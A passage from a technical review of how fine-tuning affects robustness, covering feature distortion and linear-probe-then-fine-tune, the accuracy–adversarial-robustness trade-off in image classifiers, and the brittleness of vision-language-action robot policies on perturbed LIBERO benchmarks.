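Every term in the gradient contains a training input xᵢ. Let u be a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs, meaning a kind of variation absent from the training data. Then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every example, so the gradient has no effect on Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions in the training data and leaves the rest unchanged. The same head is used for both, but it adapts to the changed features because only those affect the training error, and it then fits the unchanged ones badly.

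An example with two input numbers and one feature shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, B = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, 0.707). The only training point is (1, 0), with y = 1. The test point is (0, 1), which also has y = 1 but lies in a direction absent from the training data.

Linear probing keeps B fixed and fits a head v so that 0.707v = 1, which gives v = √2 ≈ 1.414. Its prediction for (0, 1) is 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

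Full fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and B together. The second number in B stays at 0.707, because the training point has a zero there. To find where the rest ends up, imagine training with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. The squared sizes of the head and of the feature layer then grow at the same rate:

> d(v²)/dt = d(|B|²)/dt = −4 · (f(x) − y) · f(x).

The difference v² − |B|² therefore never changes. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1. Write b for the first number in B, so that |B|² = b² + 1/2. At the end of training the network fits the training point, which gives two conditions:

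> v · b = 1 and v² − b² = −1/2.

The solution is v ≈ 0.884 and b ≈ 1.132, so the feature is now (1.132, 0.707). The model predicts the correct value for the training point, 0.884 × 1.132 ≈ 1. For (0, 1) it predicts 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.62, when the correct value is also 1. Fine-tuning increased the first component of the feature, the only one the training data covered, so the head stopped growing at 0.884. The second component stayed at 0.707, and the head would have to be 1.414 to predict (0, 1) correctly.

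Stopping early would not help, because performance in the unseen direction improves throughout training. The head grows steadily from 0 to 0.884, which raises the prediction for (0, 1) from 0 to 0.62. Fine-tuning falls short only in comparison with linear probing.

### What the theorem assumes

The general result puts a floor under the error of full fine-tuning on OOD inputs at every moment of training:

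> √(OOD error) ≥ √σ · ( (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/|w|) / (1 + |w|)² − ε )

Here w is the true rule, φ is the error of the starting head, and ε is the error of the pretrained features. The angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from training is θ, and σ measures how far the OOD inputs extend in the direction where they vary least. A random or zero head is usually far from the right one, which makes φ large.

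The proof uses the conserved quantity from the example. The features are fixed in the unseen directions, so predictions there can be right only if the head reaches its ideal value. But if the head moves that far, the features change along the training directions, and predictions there become wrong. Some inputs must therefore have a sizeable error however training goes.

The theorem applies only when the pretrained features are close to ideal for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If ε, their distance from ideal, is large, the lower bound on error is negative and therefore uninformative. The OOD inputs must also include directions outside the span of the training data, so there must be fewer training directions than input dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 training directions and 100 features as typical sizes. Under somewhat stricter conditions, they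 prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On familiar inputs, full fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because linear probing can't correct them.

They then looked for the same effects in real networks. To test early stopping, they chose each method's settings by accuracy on the shifted test data, which no developer could normally do. Full fine-tuning improved to 61.3% on average, but linear probing reached 67.1%. The order changed only on the satellite images, where full fine-tuning led 40.2% to 37.1%.

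The evidence that features move unevenly is weaker. On Living-17, full fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as expected, but only by 11%. On the satellite images, the opposite happened, and features moved further for the unfamiliar regions. Real OOD images share many directions with the training images, so some movement in their features is expected, but these measurements are far from the clear split in the linear model.

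### Linear probing first, then full fine-tuning

If a bad starting head causes the distortion, a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend LP-FT, which trains the head by linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network starting with that head. Other researchers had used this method, but not to improve robustness.

In the example, linear probing ends with v = 1.414 and a training error of zero. Both gradients contain that error as a factor, so they are zero too. Full fine-tuning therefore changes nothing. The feature stays at (0.707, 0.707), and the prediction for (0, 1) remains 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the pretrained features are perfect. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features, because probing then leaves some error and fine-tuning changes the features to reduce it.

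In the experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% under shift. It beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points under shift (8 if DomainNet is excluded). The gain did not come from longer training, since on ImageNet each of LP-FT's two stages had half as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning. On Living-17, LP-FT moved the features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

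LP-FT also had higher effective robustness. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks at points in training when both methods had 97.2% accuracy on familiar images. On STL, the LP-FT network scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%.

Other ways of protecting the features recovered part of the lost accuracy on Living-17, where full fine-tuning scored 77.7% in these runs. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the last layer gave 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%. Freezing the network and training a second one beside it gave 81.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%, about the same as linear probing alone. Starting from CLIP ViT-B/16, LP-FT scored 86.1%, between full fine-tuning at 81.5% and linear probing at 87.6%, so its fine-tuning stage can still lower accuracy somewhat.

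### When full fine-tuning is more robust

Two of the ten test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, closely resemble the original datasets, and full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer on both. Because the shift is so small, the test images probably contain few feature directions that were absent from the training data, so the better fit to the task carries over.

Weak features also reverse the result, because freezing features protects a model only if they already contain what the task needs. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older MoCo network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning then scored 71% on the new kinds of animal, and linear probing scored 66%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, gives a more extreme case, though on ordinary validation data with no shift. It compared several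 ways to adapt a model to medical images, and linear probing scored lowest, with an AUC of 59.5%. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance.)

An independent retest by Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, supports the original finding on two of three datasets. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning under shift by 10 points on Living-17 and by 35 on DomainNet. But full fine-tuning did better on both shifted test sets for CIFAR-10 (STL and CIFAR-10.1), by 8 points on one and 4 on the other. Kumar and colleagues had found linear probing ahead on STL with the same kind of pretrained network, so even the direction of the effect can vary between labs. Linear probing did worst in another experiment on DomainNet, which the next section covers.

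Trivedi and colleagues also tested whether the CIFAR-10 networks could tell ordinary images from anomalies such as random noise or pictures of textures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, full fine-tuning, which changed the features most, scored 1.00, while LP-FT scored 0.65 and linear probing 0.62. Full fine-tuning also had the highest accuracy under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10 and DomainNet, but the lowest on Living-17.

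They suggest that a second process is involved besides distortion. Neural networks tend to take shortcuts by relying on the simplest clue that predicts the label, such as a texture or a background, and such clues often fail on new data. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning reached high accuracy on the training images but only 76% on new images of the same kind, which seems better explained by a shortcut than by a mismatch between old and new features. Modifying the probing stage to discourage shortcuts improved robustness somewhat.

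The effect of full fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a frozen probe on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Fine-tuning scored lower in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT did worse with fine-tuning in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average change of −5.1 points, while CBraMod did better in 19 of 25, with an average change of +5.9. The researchers attribute EEGPT's losses to a randomly initialized head distorting good features, but they did not test that explanation by trying LP-FT or any other remedy.

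### Language models and low-rank updates

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to Transformers, the networks behind current language models. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a method that treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. After one pass through the data, the features of an input x have changed by

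> change in features = η · Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · Vᵀδᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V the starting head and δᵢ the error on training example i. The factor Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much a training step on example i affects the features of x. In the two-layer linear model it reduces to the inner product of x and xᵢ. That is zero for an input perpendicular to all the training data, which gives the earlier result. In a Transformer it need not be zero, so training can alter the features of inputs that look nothing like the training data.

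The formula also suggests a second reason why LP-FT preserves features. Probing makes the errors δᵢ smaller, as Kumar and colleagues had argued, but it also makes the head's weights much larger. Changes in the features grow in proportion to the size of the head, while the resulting changes in the output grow with its square. A large head can therefore correct the output while changing the features little. It also makes the model overconfident, which developers can reduce by dividing all the output scores by a suitable constant.

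Tomihari and Sato show that, in the linear model, LoRA updates features in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, apart from a scale factor. On this account, LoRA protects features mainly by changing them more slowly. This would fit Xia's results with CLIP, in which LoRA preserved old abilities much better at low learning rates than at high ones.

Their experiment used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than current ones. They trained it to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, negative or neutral, and tested it on three other collections of text.

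| Method | Amazon reviews (ID) | Mean of three OOD sets | Movement of features (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 58.3 | 11.6 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 54.8 | 2.2 |

Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on all three OOD sets, the opposite of the main finding for images. RoBERTa's frozen features were presumably not good enough for this task, in which case the theorem does not apply. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by less than a point on average and did worse on one set. Results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs for most methods, so the average gain may be noise.

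The results in the last column are harder to explain by feature distortion. LP-FT reduced how far features moved by a factor of about eight but gained almost nothing under shift. LoRA alone moved the features five times as far as LoRA after probing, yet scored 3.5 points higher. The distance features move is therefore a poor predictor of robustness here, as the share of original features kept was for CLIP.

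### From the linear proof to deep networks

The two-layer model has no non-linear steps, and it can't represent a task that needs a feature the network hasn't yet learned. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse such a case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their network has non-linear units that output zero for negative inputs. It has learned all but one of the features that determine the correct answers during pretraining, and it has to learn the last one during fine-tuning.

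Linear probing fails at this task because no head can make up for the missing feature. LP-FT also fails, because during the probing stage the head gives the old features the wrong weights to compensate. When full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 old features and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well for the first few epochs, then deteriorated and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning.

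Two other methods worked better in the simulation. One trains the head much faster than the layer below it, and the other penalises changes to that layer's pretrained weights. With both, the network learned the new feature and kept the old ones nearly intact, but training took many more epochs. Boursier and Flammarion prove, for an idealised version of the first method, that the number of examples required does not grow with the number of old features. Kumar and colleagues had found similar methods less effective than LP-FT on Living-17, but there the network already had most of the features it needed because it had been pretrained on unlabelled pictures of the same animals. LP-FT may therefore suit tasks that reuse old features, while slower changes to the lower layers may suit tasks that need new ones. In a related result, Anguita (2026) concludes in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes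 Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers of another simple kind of linear network let it both reuse and refine its features.

A bad starting head can't be the whole explanation in deep networks. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning of CLIP with the zero-shot classifier as its head, which already labelled about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. The network still lost 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Even a fairly good head leaves many errors to correct, and correcting them changes the features in whatever way fits the training images.

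Language models that write text usually start fine-tuning with the output layer they learned in pretraining, so there is no random head to cause the damage. The more general part of the argument still applies, because training corrects errors only on the training examples. But the two-layer proof gives no estimate of how much robustness such a model would lose.

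## Image classifiers attacked at every stage of fine-tuning

Feature distortion concerns images from a new source, whereas an adversarial attack alters images that the model already classifies correctly. Since at least 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy and resistance to such attacks conflict. If the two conflict, fine-tuning a model for higher accuracy should make it more vulnerable to attack.

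### Why the most accurate classifier can be the most fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two conflict in a simple artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, one reliable feature and d weak ones:

> x₁ = y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise
>
> x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 1 and η is small.

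Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature away from the true label, which moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

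No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the error on ordinary examples is at most δ, then

> accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ = 19δ.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. Suppose an input's reliable feature is +1 but its weak features point to −1. In ordinary data the label is almost certainly −1, and the reliable feature is wrong by chance, as it is for 5% of −1 examples. Under attack, an identical-looking input can be a +1 example whose weak features the attacker has flipped. The attacker can do this to the 95% of +1 examples whose reliable feature is correct. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so each point of ordinary accuracy it gains by trusting the weak features lowers its accuracy under attack by 95/5 = 19 points.

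| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with at least | 96% | at most 76% |
| Any classifier with at least | 99% | at most 19% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data themselves. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image and then trains the model on the altered version:

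> minimise the average over training examples of max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y).

Here δ is the alteration to the image. In the artificial task, adversarial training makes the classifier depend on the reliable feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. With real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset.

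### Whether real images force the choice

The proof depends on the classes overlapping. The noise in the weak features is unbounded, so some +1 examples look exactly like −1 examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched for the closest pair with different labels.

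| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest pair in training set | Distance as a multiple of attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In each dataset, the test images were further than this from any training image with a different label. Every distance is at least three times the usual attack size, and twice is enough for a robust classifier to exist. If images in different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. Moving an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict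 comes from current training methods rather than from image classification itself.

This shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it in practice, because the construction needs the distance to every possible image of each class and a developer has only a sample. The distance measure also makes it easy for images to count as far apart, since two that look alike can be far apart if they differ a lot at one pixel.

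In practice, Yang and colleagues still found a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its *training* images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced this gap between training and new images. With one training method on SVHN, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalizing from the training images and emphasizes the amount of training data.

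So the data may allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favor such a classifier. Its objective rewards any feature that helps on the training images, even one that an attacker could easily flip.

### Attacking 231 models during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of ordinary fine-tuning by fine-tuning 231 models from ViT-Base, an image network pretrained on the 14 million labelled pictures of ImageNet-21k. They used five datasets for the attacks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (256 varied categories), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). They used a sixth, DomainNet, to test natural shift.

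They compared seven methods. Full fine-tuning and linear probing are the two extremes. The other five train at most a few per cent as many weights as the whole network contains:

- BitFit changes only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.
- LoRA is applied here to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image.
- Adapter inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers.
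- Compacter does the same with a more compressed kind of module.
- (IA)³ learns factors that scale the network's internal signals up or down.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. If a pixel moves further than a set limit from its original value, the attack pulls it back to that limit. Li and colleagues used 15 steps of 0.25/255 and a limit of 1/255, about an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack could change a value by no more than one level.

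Most earlier work attacked only finished models. Li and colleagues attacked theirs during training, every 50 steps up to step 700 and less often afterwards. On Caltech256, models trained with BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary images within 1,000 steps and finished near that level. When the attack changed images by one brightness level, accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

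The loss of robustness is relative to an earlier checkpoint of the same model, not to the pretrained network, which had no trained final layer for these categories and so could not have labelled the images. Fine-tuning first gave the model some robustness as it learned the task, then removed more than half of that robustness. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

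The decline was steeper on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable while ordinary accuracy rose its last 2 points. On Caltech256 and the bird and dog datasets, accuracy under attack peaked and then fell sharply as ordinary accuracy rose roughly its last 10 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network had already learned the ten CIFAR-10 categories, whereas telling 200 bird species apart required fine details that an attacker can easily disturb. The published version of *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds Places365, a dataset of 1.8 million scene images, but accuracy reached only about 50%, and about 5% under attack, too low to show a clear trend.

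The pattern fits the story of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a model gains its last points of accuracy from fragile features. But Li and colleagues infer this from the curves and did not measure which features the networks used. Their mathematical argument for it is also weak. They begin with a classifier that averages d weak features and let fine-tuning double the weight on k of them. They then calculate how strong the features must be for 99% accuracy:

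> η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d).

By this formula, full fine-tuning (k = d) can work with weaker features than lighter methods can, and is therefore more fragile. However, the calculation treats the noise in the two copies of each feature as independent. Using both copies only doubles every weight, which doesn't change any prediction, so the requirement for full fine-tuning should still be 2.33/√d. The evidence for the conclusion therefore has to come from the experiments.

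### Which methods gave the better balance

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's accuracy against its robustness. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a method balances accuracy and robustness better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
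|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit did best on the two CIFAR datasets, at 82% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter did best on the other three, by 24% on Caltech256, 35% on the birds and 58% on the dogs. The paper's text assigns some of these percentages to the wrong datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that changing only the bias terms suits simple tasks, while harder tasks need changes to the attention layers.

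The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. BitFit was only 0.01 behind Compacter on each of the three harder datasets, so it was the best method or close to it on all five. LoRA and Adapter also work in or around the attention layers, and both did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech256. The table does support the view that the two extremes are poor choices. Full fine-tuning and linear probing were both below average on every dataset. Linear probing freezes the features, which left the network too little room to learn the task and protected robustness no better than full fine-tuning did.

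The area also increases with robustness at any point in training, including at checkpoints a developer would normally discard. On Caltech256, BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning all ended near 10% accuracy under attack. LoRA and Adapter declined only slightly more gradually than the other two, so stopping early probably matters more than the choice among these methods.

### A different result for natural shift

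DomainNet contains about 587,000 images in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with accuracy on the familiar one but levelled off at a lower value. It fell slightly at the end of fine-tuning, when accuracy on the familiar style also fell. They found no trade-off like the one in their attack tests.

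Full fine-tuning did best on the unfamiliar styles, at 73% on average, and linear probing did worst, at 61%. The other methods were close to full fine-tuning. These figures are each model's peak during training, so they leave out any later decline. A developer without images in the new styles couldn't tell which checkpoint had the peak accuracy. The figures also don't correct for accuracy on the familiar style, so a method can score higher only because it learned the task better.

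The accuracy levels are also surprisingly high. Models trained only on doodles averaged 72% elsewhere, more than the 64% of models trained on photographs, even though the network had learned mostly from photographs before fine-tuning. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports much lower accuracy on the same collection, DomainNet, for models trained on all its photographs and tested on its sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art.

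| Pretrained network | Method | Photographs (ID) | Mean of four other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 82.0 | 34.5 |
| MoCo ResNet-50 | Linear probing | 73.0 | 26.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 80.9 | 34.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Linear probing | 52.6 | 21.3 |

Li and colleagues give no formula for their measure, so part of the difference may come from how they calculated it. But the ranking is the same in both papers, which makes it more credible than the levels.

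This result is the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found on DomainNet sketches, where linear probing scored 24 points higher than fine-tuning on other image styles. The likely reason is how well each method learned the task. Linear probing also did better on sketches after training on about 20,000 of them, but it was 9 to 28 points behind on photographs after training on the full set. In each comparison, the method that did better on the training style also did better on the others. Linear probing is therefore a poor safeguard when the frozen features can't support the task, even if it protects good features in other cases.

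Li and colleagues' finding of no trade-off also shouldn't be extended to every fine-tuned model. Like the BiT models, their network started with an untrained final layer, so fine-tuning was almost certain to improve it, whereas CLIP already had zero-shot accuracy that fine-tuning could reduce.

### Fine-tuning a model to withstand attacks

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives a more direct comparison because it measures both kinds of robustness on the same models. It fine-tunes CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and attacks it with a limit of 4/255, four times the limit that Li and colleagues used. The table includes two existing forms of adversarial training for CLIP, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and the paper's own method, GRACE. The three natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R.

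| Method | ImageNet | Mean of three shifts | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 55.6 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 24.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 41.6 | 8.2 | 26.8 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 20.0 | 25.4 |

Fine-tuning may still affect adversarial robustness despite the zeros, because an attack that defeats every ordinary model can't show whether one has become easier to fool than another. The much weaker attack in Li and colleagues' experiments could show such a difference.

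Making a model robust to one kind of unexpected input can apparently make it worse at handling another. TeCoA and PMG-AFT gained about 25 points under attack but lost 14 to 18 under natural shift compared with the original CLIP. An earlier paper, *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023), described adversarially trained models as exceptionally vulnerable to some out-of-distribution images.

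GRACE avoided most of this cost. It restricts changes to LoRA corrections, which keeps the model near its starting point, and trains on attacked images while also disturbing the weights themselves. A further penalty compares three feature vectors for each image: from the original, from the attacked version, and from the network with disturbed weights. It measures the volume of the solid that the three vectors span, which is zero when they coincide:

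> penalty = √|det G|, where G is the 3 × 3 table of inner products between the vectors.

When the researchers added the components separately, disturbing the weights produced most of the gain under attack, while the feature penalty helped with natural shift. Compared with plain fine-tuning, GRACE scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet and 1.6 lower under the three shifts, but 25 higher under attack. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the training method. Still, GRACE's accuracy under attack was only about a third of its ordinary accuracy, and on ImageNet-A it remained almost 13 points below the original CLIP.

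Other results from 2026 also suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy is partly avoidable. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that robustness and ordinary accuracy depend partly on layers at different depths in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models. Its method, R-Adapt, uses this to improve robustness on 18 benchmarks with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *AGFT* (2026) is designed to preserve how CLIP ranks the categories for an image. On ordinary images, the fine-tuned model's five most probable categories overlapped with the original model's by 62%, compared with 48% for TeCoA. Across its 15 datasets, there was still a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and the developer had to choose the balance.

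### From one kind of robustness to the other

Li and colleagues' two results suggest that adversarial and natural robustness change separately during fine-tuning, but the results come from different datasets. The CLIP comparison is stronger evidence because it tests the same models for both kinds of robustness. WiSE-FT kept the original CLIP's accuracy under the three natural shifts but had no resistance to attack. PMG-AFT had the highest ImageNet accuracy under attack but lost 14 points under the natural shifts. Taori and colleagues likewise found a near-zero correlation between the two kinds of robustness on ImageNet-V2 among models trained in different ways.

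PGD searches for the classifier's weaknesses, while natural shifts occur independently of them. A fragile feature can therefore remain useful on sketches and paintings even if an attacker can easily exploit it. A fall in adversarial accuracy during fine-tuning is good evidence that the model has become easier to attack, but weak evidence that it will make more errors on images from a new camera or hospital. Stable accuracy on such images is equally weak evidence that the model would withstand an attack.

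## Robot policies that master a benchmark and fail when the scene changes

Natural shifts are a harder test for robots than for image classifiers. Every movement a robot makes changes what its cameras see, so a small error can put it in a situation that no training example covered, whereas a classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next.

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and output the next movements of the arm and gripper. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, combines image encoders with the language model Llama 2. It divides each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and treats each step as a token, so it predicts movements the way a language model predicts words. Its developers pretrained it on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories.

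To teach such a model a new task, developers record people operating the robot, then apply supervised fine-tuning using the recorded movements instead of example text. They often have fewer than 100 of these demonstrations, as Yadav, Zhou and colleagues note in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025).

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, is a simulator in which a robot arm does tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Developers usually report success rates on 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts that are hard to see. A policy can therefore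 score well by repeating memorised movements.

### Changing the camera, the robot and the objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten published models without further training. The table gives success rates for five of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and π0 is a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

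| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Robot's start | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
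| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

Several policies with about 95% success on the standard tasks fell below 30% when the camera or the arm's starting position changed. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but their size varied widely. Some turned the camera by as little as 2°, while others moved it up to twice as far away or shifted it around the scene by much larger angles.

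Removing the wrist camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 2 points on the standard tasks, but by 43 points when the main camera moved. The view from the wrist changes little when the main camera moves, so the policy can still rely on it.

The layout scores in the table look fairly good because they combine two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects lowered several models' scores only slightly, while moving the target object lowered them much more. LIBERO-PRO tests movement separately by swapping the positions of objects. On this test, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in all four suites, and the newer π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

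Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured how far an object has to move before a policy fails. They compared π0.5 with their own much smaller model, RageVLA, on the ten Object tasks. These are the success rates when the object moved along one axis of the table:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
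| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

RageVLA learned from LIBERO demonstrations that Singh and Kanjilal had rearranged. They gave the objects new positions and orientations, then moved the recorded path of the gripper to match:

> new gripper pose = (new object pose) · (old object pose)⁻¹ · (old gripper pose).

This keeps the movement the same relative to the object. The researchers replayed each new demonstration in the simulator and kept it only if it succeeded. A policy trained on such data can't succeed by memorising one path. RageVLA also receives an explicit list of object positions, and the experiments don't separate the benefit of the list from that of the varied data. RageVLA was weaker along the table's other axis, where its success rate fell to 49.5% at 28 cm, although in a tenth of those episodes no policy could have succeeded because the object or basket was out of place.

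### How much the instruction matters

Fei and colleagues found that the policies seemed fairly robust to new wording because their actions often depended little on the instruction. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks, but much worse on the Long tasks. When the researchers replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in both the instruction and the goal, policies usually still picked up the original object, and success fell almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the movements were nearly the same when the instruction was a string of random letters.

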